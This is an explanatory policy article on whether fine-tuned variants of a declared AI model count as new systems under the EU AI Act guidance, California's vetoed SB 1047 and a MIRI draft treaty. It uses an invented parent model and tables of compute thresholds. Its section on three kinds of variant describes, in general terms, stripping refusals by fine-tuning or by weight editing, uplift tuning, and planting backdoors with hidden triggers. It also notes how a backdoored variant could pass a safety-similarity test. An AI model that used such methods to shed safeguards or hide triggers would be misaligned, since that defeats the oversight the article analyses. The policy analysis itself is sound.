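# Do fine-tuned variants of a declared AI model count as new systems under an AI agreement?

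## What a declared model is and how variants are made from it

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). To check that everyone keeps to such an agreement, states would probably need declarations, which are reports in which a company or a state tells an authority, or the other parties, about its most powerful AI models. After a model is declared, its developer, a customer or sometimes a stranger can train it a little further to produce a version that answers requests the original refused, or that is better at breaking into computers. The original is the parent, and any changed version of it is a variant (also called a derivative or modified model in legal texts). The agreement's drafters have to decide whether a variant needs its own declaration or is covered by its parent's.

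### Weights and training

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. When someone types a question, a computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then uses the weights in a fixed pattern of arithmetic, called the architecture, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture has the model and can run it.

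A model's weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first large run, called pre-training, computers process trillions of tokens of text and change the weights slightly at each step, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing requests for help with a nerve agent. Those habits come from post-training, which is all the training done after pre-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores, and fine-tuning on examples of good answers.

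Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the first training run used. The operation is the same whoever does it, so other people can often use it to remove refusals that a developer added by fine-tuning. Experimenters have done this cheaply.

Who can make a variant depends on who has access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its weights. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's own servers, but some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, where customers send in examples and use the resulting variant without receiving its weights.

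### Counting the training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training a model. There is a rule of thumb for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the formula with worked examples. For instance, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

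The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models now use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. The Commission's more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which for these models gives roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens.

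What to count is less clear when training starts from somebody else's weights. The European Commission wants developers to include the training that went into any existing weights they build on when they estimate cumulative compute. By that method, a variant always has at least as much compute as its parent, however small the change. A rule could instead count only the compute the modifier added, which is tiny for a small change. The Commission does not require developers to count the older model's training in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. Distillation does not transfer weights, so a distilled model is not strictly a changed version of the older one, even if it ends up with much the same abilities.

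### The model and the system around it

People often say "model" when they mean the whole product. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that almost all of them distinguished poorly between models and systems. They propose defining a model narrowly, as trained parameters and their architecture. A system would then consist of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and any other components that connect or accompany them.

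Under this definition, the model doesn't include the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message) or a database from which the product looks things up. Fine-tuning does change the model, even when it leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that attaches to them. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use by itself. So someone could publish a variant as a small file for other people to combine with a parent model they already have.

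Filters that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues say that a filter with trained parameters may belong to the model, but elsewhere they class filters as system components. Under their test, several trained parts form one model if they work together to produce a single result and cannot do so separately. A screening program that can run by itself seems to fail that test and fall outside the model.

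The distinction between a model and a system matters because there are two ways to get a chatbot to stop refusing. An operator can switch off an output filter, which changes the system but not the weights, so it doesn't create a variant. Someone can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which changes the weights and creates a variant. A user might not be able to tell which has happened. An agreement that covers only models would need a separate rule for the filter, no matter how much safety depended on it.

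Company documents don't help much here. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. A declaration filed under a product's name could therefore cover more than a set of weights, or leave it unclear what it covers. Sun and colleagues address what the modifier has modified, a question that comes before how big a modification has to be to make a new model, which they do not try to settle.

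### What a declaration is for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) uses "declare" to mean confidential self-reporting. Under its scheme, organisations with large computing clusters would report which clusters they own and what they run on them, including model weights, training data and training code. Inspectors would check the reports with technology that lets them confirm a claim without taking away the confidential information behind it.

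A declaration gives notice that a model exists. Inspectors can then test the model, for example to see how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and an agreement can set limits on that particular model. Baker and colleagues discuss a hypothetical rule called a halt, under which a developer would stop developing or widely deploying a model while its risks look unmanageable. They describe further development in breach of a halt as creating a new model.

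Whether a variant counts as new affects all of this. If it does, somebody has to file for it, possibly a small company or a hobbyist with no connection to the parent's developer. Inspectors may also have to repeat their tests, because a result that depended on the parent's refusals is weak evidence about a variant without them. Limits are harder, since a variant that counts as new might not be covered by a restriction that names its parent, while one that counts as the same model might keep a permission granted to the parent because of safeguards the variant lacks.

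No international agreement that requires such declarations is in force. Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and noted that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Drafts of such an agreement exist, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. A legally binding treaty on AI had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set up a register of powerful models.

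In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). This falls far short of an agreement to declare models to each other. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) said that workable ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments still needed further research and testing.

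Domestic law has gone further. The European Union's binding AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider, roughly the company that develops such a model and markets it under its own name, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines on who has these duties are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have self-reporting requirements, and cautions that these do not replace outside checks.

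### Three kinds of variant

Most variants are harmless, such as a model tuned to write in a company's house style or to handle Finnish better. Three kinds cause most of the difficulty for an agreement, and safety researchers make all three on purpose.

A safeguard-stripped variant has lost its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The usual method is to fine-tune the parent on examples in which it complies. Another method, which needs almost no training, is to find the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress it. Researchers want such variants because refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. A tester who asks an ordinary model for help with a dangerous virus mostly learns whether it refuses, not how much it could help.

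An uplift-tuned variant has had extra training in a dangerous task, perhaps on specialist biology texts or with rewards for solving hacking exercises. Developers make these variants to estimate the worst that a determined misuser could get out of a model. The estimate is especially useful before an open-weight release, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

A backdoored variant behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears. For example, it might write sound computer code but insert security holes whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Researchers plant backdoors to practise finding them. One team trains the variant, and another team, which does not know the trigger, tries to work out what is wrong with it. Because the first team knows the right answer, it can grade the second team's methods.

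Nothing in the weights has to distinguish a copy made for research from one made for an attack.

### An invented parent and its variants

Suppose a company has declared a model with 250 billion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training compute was about 6 × (2.5×10^11) × (1×10^14), or 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which is fifteen times the EU's threshold. The model has four variants. Variant A has had its safeguards removed, Variant B has been fine-tuned for uplift, and Variant C has had a backdoor added. Another company made Variant D by heavily retraining the parent for its own purposes.

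The last column of the table gives the compute in hours on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. The conversion uses the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, which together give about 4.9×10^14 operations a second. All figures for the variants count only the added training.

| | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of parent's compute | H100 chip-hours |
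|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 100 trillion | 1.5×10^26 | 100% | 84 million |
| Variant A (safeguard-stripped) | 10 million | 1.5×10^19 | 0.00001% | 8 |
| Variant B (uplift-tuned) | 4 billion | 6×10^21 | 0.004% | 3,400 |
| Variant C (backdoored) | 1 million | 1.5×10^18 | 0.000001% | 0.8 |
| Variant D (heavily retrained) | 28 trillion | 4.2×10^25 | 28% | 24 million |

Weights this large would not fit on a single chip, so the maker of Variant A would in practice rent multiple chips for a short time, which is still a small job. The Commission lets developers report compute with an error of up to 30%, which for the parent is 4.5×10^25 FLOP. That margin is larger than all of Variant D's added training compute and about three million times Variant A's.

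Whether a variant crosses a compute threshold can depend on whether its parent's training counts. Scholefield and colleagues collected thresholds from treaty proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. If only added training counts, Variant D is over all four thresholds, Variant B is over only the lowest, and Variants A and C are under all of them. If the parent's training counts too, all four variants are over every threshold. Scholefield and colleagues also report disagreement about whether compute thresholds should include post-training.

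The amounts also affect what an inspector could notice. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Variant D fits that description, using about 10,000 chips for a little over three months. The other three variants are far smaller, and Baker and colleagues accept that their methods would not necessarily verify rules on jobs of that size. They think two of their six approaches might also work for the small-scale use of powerful models: security features built into the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips.

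## The view that a variant inherits its parent's status

One possible rule, called inheritance here, is that a variant takes its parent's legal status. The parent's declaration covers all its variants, so they need none of their own. EU guidance applies this rule to the changes a developer makes to its own model. A California bill that nearly became law in 2024 would have applied it to almost all changes, whoever made them.

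### The argument for one declaration per family

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Most of what makes a variant dangerous comes from its parent's training.
2. The parent's developer knows more about the model than the people who change it later.
3. An authority can keep up with one declaration for each family, but not with one for each variant.
4. So the parent's developer should make a single declaration, and it should cover the variants.

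The claim about training is plausible for the invented company's models. Making Variants A, B and C took at most 0.004% as much compute as training the parent, and they probably got nearly all of their ability in chemistry or software from it. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes third parties as changing a model's "character, but not its fundamental intelligence". But compute is a rough guide to danger, and a little training on the right material could matter much more than its share of the compute suggests.

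The claim about knowledge has some support in EU practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary commitments that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. A company may use an already assessed model as a safety benchmark for another only if it has enough insight into the first model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, a company counts as having this insight into any model it developed itself. For somebody else's model, it needs all the information required for a full risk assessment. A hobbyist who fine-tunes downloaded open weights usually lacks the training data and the developer's unpublished test results. But the hobbyist knows what the fine-tuning was for, and the developer may not know that it happened.

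The most practical argument for this view is that it is easier to administer. People unknown to an authority can make any number of variants of an open-weight model, most of them harmless. If each variant counted as a new system, the authority would have to find the people who made it before it could collect anything from them, but it already knows who developed the parent.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the developer's information about the parent also describes the variants. It also matters what a variant inherits. A variant could share its parent's place on a register without sharing the parent's test results or permission to be on the market. Inheritance is easiest to defend for the place on the register.

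### California's "covered model derivative"

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, so its rules never took effect. (SB 53, the state's later law on powerful models, treats changed models differently.) The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on the developer of a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

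- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer and took on a developer's duties. Variant D's extra training used 4.2×10^25 operations and cost about $48 million, if an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent (an illustrative price). Both figures are above the thresholds, so Variant D would have been a new covered model.

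The rule for smaller fine-tunes seems to have had a drafting mistake. In June 2024 it had only the compute limit, but the final version also had the $10 million condition, worded as in the definition of a new covered model. Read literally, the final rule made a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour and the chip speeds assumed for the invented variants, $10 million buys about 9×10^24 operations, so only fine-tunes between that figure and 3×10^25 would have produced derivatives. Variants A, B and C cost far less, so they would have been neither derivatives nor new covered models.

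Nobody seems to have intended this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* (2024) describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. But the wording did cause confusion. The legal blog Inside Global Tech said in 2024 that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3×10^25 operations, which is nearly the reverse of the rule. The bill also defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing a model to additional data. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights directly would therefore probably have created a derivative regardless of cost, even though a cheap fine-tune with the same result would not.

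On the intended reading, a developer that had already filed a statement of compliance for a parent model did not have to file another for a derivative. Developers had to send the statement to the state's Attorney General within 30 days of first releasing a covered model, or of first using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

The bill did not treat a derivative as safe because its parent had been found safe. In its statement, the developer had to assess the harm that derivatives might cause, and it had 72 hours to report safety incidents involving any derivatives under its control. The bill also prohibited the developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical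 infrastructure.

### One model from pre-training onwards

In the EU, whether a variant inherits its parent's status depends on who makes the change. In section 2.2 of its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model after that belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". This applies whether the work happens before or after release, and even if the provider hires someone else to do it.

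The Commission takes this view because developers' methods make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A developer might store the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run (quantisation), or combine the weights of several models (merging). If each step made a new model, a company could owe the Commission many sets of documentation for what it sells as one product. Merging also complicates the Commission's own rule, because a merged model can descend from two large pre-training runs, and section 2.2 gives no way to choose between them.

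Section 2.2 also doesn't limit how much the provider can change the model. If the invented company had made Variant D itself, D would be the same model as its parent, despite all the extra training. A company could even use more compute for reinforcement learning than it used for pre-training and still have the same model. The Commission has a separate test for changes made by others, which compares the added compute with a third of the original compute.

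Treating a variant as the same model saves the provider little work. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. In effect, the Commission has replaced a series of declarations with a single one that the provider must keep updating.

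### Versions without safeguards

A single declaration could still mislead if the developer described only the version that customers see. The EU code addresses this in the glossary of its Safety and Security chapter, where Samwald and colleagues note that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the matching versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

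If the parent's developer keeps an in-house "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, that version is part of the model whose risk the developer must assess. The glossary leaves it unclear whether a version that an outsider makes from downloaded weights also counts. But the code is meant to be read together with the Commission's guidance, which treats changes by outsiders separately.

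Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the versions that are on the market or in use, including differences in their safeguards and risks, so one report can cover versions with different test results. If a deliberate change would materially undermine the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must complete a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The code lists further post-training as an example of a change that might require an update.

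### How Variants A, B and C fare

The argument fits Variant A best, because removing the safeguards left its abilities roughly the same as its parent's. Under the EU code, the parent's evaluators should have had access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which should behave much like Variant A. If they evaluated that version well, the parent's file already contains good evidence of how dangerous Variant A is, and a second file would mostly repeat it.

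It is less clear that the parent's file would be enough for Variant B, the uplift-tuned one. The code requires evaluators to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. Variant B's training would cost about $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a careful developer could afford to try something similar. But the developer might lack the data. If Variant B's maker had unpublished laboratory records, for example, the developer's own attempt could produce a weaker model, and the parent's file would then understate the danger.

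The argument mostly fails for Variant C. Its skill at writing code comes from the parent, but the danger comes from the hidden trigger, which the parent does not have. Testing the parent more thoroughly, with or without its safeguards, would not reveal a backdoor that somebody adds later. The parent's developer would know about the trigger only if it had planted the backdoor itself, for research, in which case it could list Variant C as a version in its report. If an outsider made Variant C, the parent's declaration would give an inspector no reason to look for a backdoor.

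### A permitted parent and a prohibited variant

Critics of inheritance can object that it lets a prohibited variant escape the rules because its parent is permitted. An early draft of SB 1047 had a crude form of this problem. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the draft exempted derivatives from most requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives. A developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments fixed this by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

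In a subtler version of the objection, Variant A keeps a permission that inspectors gave its parent because of the parent's safeguards.

Defenders of inheritance can reply that the inspectors should have assessed the parent as if its safeguards were gone. Both the Californian and the European texts reflect this idea. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis, SB 1047's spring draft counted a "hazardous capability" even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. The final bill dropped that term but required developers to explain how their tests addressed post-training modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards. The European Commission does not let a provider avoid the "systemic risk" label by pointing to its safeguards.

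Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who followed the bill closely, argued in *Q and A on proposed SB 1047* (2024) that developers of open-weight models should assume a malicious user will start by stripping out the safety training. He concluded that a developer whose plan relied on the model's refusals should find another.

If developers and inspectors do this properly, the parent's status already reflects the worst that anyone could easily turn it into, so inheriting that status would not understate Variant A's risk. The standard is demanding, however. It may exaggerate the risk of a closed model with well-protected weights, since outsiders cannot get at the weights to change them, though SB 1047 did let developers take safeguards into account "as appropriate". For an open-weight model, it may rule out release once the model is capable enough. Mowshowitz accepted that this point might come and thought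 developers should then change what they release.

Another way to deal with the sheltering problem is to make variants earn their parent's clearance. The EU code has a test that could serve, although Samwald and colleagues wrote it to reduce duties for models in general, not for variants in particular. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one if it meets three conditions:

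- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.
- There are no known differences, in safeguards for example, that would materially increase the risk.

Variant A would fail because of its missing safeguards, and Variant B should fail on its scores if the benchmarks cover the skill it was tuned for. But Variant C could pass, because its scores might match the parent's exactly and an assessor unaware of the backdoor would have no *known* difference to report.

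### What a developer can foresee

The other main objection is that developers cannot foresee everything people will do to their models. In spring 2024, this objection focused on retraining, because SB 1047 then set no limit on how much a model could be retrained and still count as a derivative. The bill placed all the requirements for a derivative on the original developer.

Mowshowitz gave the example of a company, Acme, that takes Meta's open-weight Llama 3 400B and trains it with another 10^27 operations, far more than Meta had used. The draft would have made Meta, not Acme, responsible for the result. One critic went further, saying that a developer arguably couldn't release even untrained weights, since somebody could train them into something dangerous. Mowshowitz doubted that courts would accept such an absurd reading but wanted the text fixed anyway. He suggested that a model should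 stop counting as a derivative once the added training passed either 10^26 operations or some share of the original compute, perhaps 10%, 25% or 50%.

The bill did include a limit. An amended text from early June set it at 25% of the original compute, and the Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed 3×10^25. For a parent just over the bill's 10^26 threshold, the two limits are close. For a parent ten times larger, the fixed limit is only 3% of the original compute, so responsibility would have passed to the modifier much sooner than under the 25% rule. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the limit.

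One of the critics who had raised the retraining problem thought a limit was not enough. The critic told Mowshowitz that patching such cases one at a time was bad design, because there were probably others. The critic preferred a general duty on developers to ensure that releasing a model would not make dangerous capabilities significantly easier to acquire.

The limit also made original developers responsible for a very wide range of possible changes to their models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a developer would have to guarantee that its model would remain safe after additional training using nearly a third of the original compute, and wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible." It gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution. OpenAI's guidance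 for customers suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one token for every 65 million in the original training.

In August the bill's supporters responded by asking less of developers. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) that developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". If a bad actor made a safe model highly dangerous, the original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the bad actor could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. This is fairly close to the general duty the critic had asked for.

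It is still hard to say when a parent model has materially enabled what a variant does. Another critic, Nick Moran, compared the bill to a ban on selling blank books because somebody might write weapons instructions in one. He imagined a model whose developer had taught it no chemistry, and a stranger who then fine-tuned it on chemical weapons manuals.

Mowshowitz replied that the comparison depends on who does most of the work. Nearly all the effort in a weapons manual goes into the writing, and blank paper is easy to come by. If a tiny fine-tune turns a model into a useful weapons adviser, the developer did most of the work and should answer for the result, provided the variant helps substantially more than the manuals alone would. If the fine-tune costs about as much as the original training, the parent is more like a blank book. By that reasoning, the parent's developer should answer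 for Variants A and B, assuming they are dangerous, because they cost so little to make. The reasoning is weaker for Variant C, which also cost little, because its maker supplied both the harmful purpose and the trigger.

Calvin wrote that under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not be a developer and would have no obligations under the bill. Separate modifiers also did not have to add their training together. If three unrelated companies had trained the same model in turn, each using 2×10^25 operations, the total would have been twice the limit, but none of them would have become a developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal standards to catch companies that split up a training run on purpose.

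## The view that enough added training makes a variant new

On this view, the parent's declaration covers a variant until the added training passes a set amount of compute. The variant then counts as a new model, and whoever did the training has to declare it. SB 1047 let most variants inherit their parent's status until someone added a certain amount of training. The European Commission uses a similar cut-off for changes made by anyone other than the original developer.

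Compute is a convenient test because a modifier can work it out in advance from the number of chips and the hours booked. Nobody has to test the finished variant or agree on what counts as dangerous. A high enough threshold also exempts the many people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes. But the view holds only if compute is a decent measure of how much a model has changed, and if people can't easily make the changes that matter while staying under the threshold.

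### The Commission's test for outside modifiers

The AI Act doesn't settle when a changed model becomes a new one. One of its recitals (explanatory passages before the articles) mentions only that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) addresses the question for downstream modifiers, which are people or companies that change a model without being its original provider or acting on the provider's behalf.

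The Commission begins with the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It concludes that someone who modifies a model should become a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality (roughly, the range of tasks it can do competently), its capabilities or its systemic risk.

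It would be hard for a small company to judge what is "significant", so the Commission adds an "indicative criterion":

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × parent's training compute

The criterion indicates significant change but doesn't define it, so a modification below the threshold could in principle be significant, and one above it could be insignificant. The European Commission is blunter in an FAQ, where it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who read only the FAQ would conclude that a modifier who uses less than a third never becomes a provider, but the guidelines don't guarantee that.

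Like the guidelines, the FAQ isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says each case will need its own assessment. The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines in 2026, as its web page still offered only the July 2025 version in May. The AI Office has also published answers to questions from companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that one part of these answers covers models that someone else has modified, but mentions no new figure.

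The guidance matters more now that the AI Office can enforce the rules. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office gained those powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

### Above the line

If the parent is a systemic-risk model and the modifier passes the test, the European Commission presumes that the variant is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will meet it, so the notice may be due before training has finished. The notice must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the modifier estimated it. In EU practice, this notice is the closest equivalent to a separate declaration for a variant.

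The modifier can argue to the Commission that the variant is not among the most advanced models and so should not count as a systemic risk. The modifier has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

The indicative one-third criterion leaves a gap when the parent model is slightly too small to be presumed a systemic risk. Suppose a parent took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and an outsider adds 2.5×10^24, or 31%. The total, 1.05×10^25, is over the Act's threshold. But the outsider added less than a third of the parent's compute, so the criterion doesn't make it a provider, and the original provider did none of the extra training. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, but section 3.2 doesn't clearly require anyone to tell it that the model exists.

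### Why a third, and why a fraction

The Commission gives several reasons for the line. It expects a change this large to matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model, so the modifier should document it. The modifier will probably have used a lot of new data, which makes the Act's copyright rules relevant. And if the parent is a systemic-risk model, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk.

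The point about foresight answers the complaint that developers cannot predict everything people will do to their models. It implies that the parent's provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and deal with them in its own risk assessment. But the guidelines cite no evidence that the provider can no longer foresee the effects at a third, rather than at a tenth or a half. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and shows that the figure was kept after a public consultation.

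There is a clearer argument for using a fraction instead of a fixed number. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A billion tokens of legal documents would take about 1.5×10^21 FLOP on the invented parent, with its 250 billion active parameters, but only 2.3×10^19 on a model with 3.8 billion. Under a fixed limit, one company might become a provider and the other not, although both had done the same thing. With a fraction, the number of parameters cancels out:

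(6 × parameters × added tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = added tokens ÷ original tokens

So the criterion is roughly whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as its developer did. This approximation is looser for reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate attempts. The criterion is a reasonable measure of how much more material the model was trained on, but it doesn't account for what that material was. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

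A threshold set as a fraction of the parent's compute is awkward for the largest models, because the allowance grows with the parent. A third of the invented parent's compute is 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A company that trained its own model with 4.2×10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission. The maker of Variant D used the same amount to train somebody else's weights further and probably got a more capable model, but Variant D falls below the one-third threshold.

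### When the parent's compute is unknown

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the parent model. One of the main complaints in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an article by compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), is that the threshold may be hard to apply without information from the original provider.

The European Commission has a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the parent model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the parent is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For other parents, it is a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

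For any parent trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule. The invented parent was trained with fifteen times that much compute, so its line under the fallback is a fifteenth of its line under the ordinary rule. This is a cautious way to treat an unknown parent, but an outsider's variant can then count as a new model just because the developer kept the parent's training compute secret. It also gives the outsider a reason to estimate that compute, and to estimate high.

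An honest error in estimating the parent's compute can change whether a variant counts as new. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the parent's developer could report 1.2×10^26 FLOP for a run that took 1.5×10^26. The one-third threshold would then be 4×10^25 FLOP instead of 5×10^25, and Variant D would exceed it.

### A limit on training runs

An agreement could instead set a fixed limit on training, regardless of who does it or how much training the parent model had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal drafted at MIRI, sets such a limit. It aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. A register of models would not do that, so the draft regulates training runs, whether or not they produce a new model.

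Under the draft, a training run is any process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, so every fine-tune is a training run in its own right. The main limits are:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training runs are banned.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training runs are banned, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
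- Above 10^22 FLOP, a state must report a run before it begins and get approval.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, there is no oversight.

Post-training has a separate limit because of models that people have already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have open weights. They think it is too late to stop people from using those models but still possible to stop large modifications. Without a lower limit for post-training, anyone could take a model already above the ban's threshold and add almost another 10^24 FLOP of training.

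They would have preferred to limit a trained model's abilities. But they say nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, and compute is a measure they can use in the meantime.

Oversight in the monitored band is much more intrusive than the EU's notification requirement. For modifications of an existing model, the band covers 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. The state must submit a compute estimate and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. The staff can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

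Scher and colleagues chose the bottom of the band partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so nobody is likely to do it by accident. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. They also want to watch medium-sized runs to see how much more people can get out of the same compute as methods improve. If the limits turned out to be too loose, the head of the technical staff could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree.

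A fixed compute limit restricts large models more than small ones. For the invented parent, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 67 billion more tokens, less than a thousandth of its original training data. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters, it is enough for about 4.4 trillion, which is more than the 3.3 trillion in the Commission's example of a model that size. Someone could therefore retrain the small model completely without breaking the ban, although inspectors would have to approve the run. This makes the limit poorly suited to deciding when a model has become a different one, but it is still a sensible way to stop people from adding to the most capable models.

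### The invented variants under each rule

The table compares the added training of the uplift-tuned Variant B and the heavily retrained Variant D with each line. The last two columns give that training as a multiple of the line, so anything above 1 is over it. The MIRI rows assume that the parent is older than the agreement, since its own training would otherwise be 150 times the ban's threshold.

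| Rule | Line for added training (FLOP) | Variant B (6×10^21) | Variant D (4.2×10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance, parent's compute known | 5×10^25 | 0.00012 | 0.84 |
| EU guidance, parent's compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 | 0.0018 | 13 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3×10^25 | 0.0002 | 1.4 |
| MIRI draft, ban | 10^23 | 0.06 | 420 |
| MIRI draft, report and approval | 10^22 | 0.6 | 4,200 |

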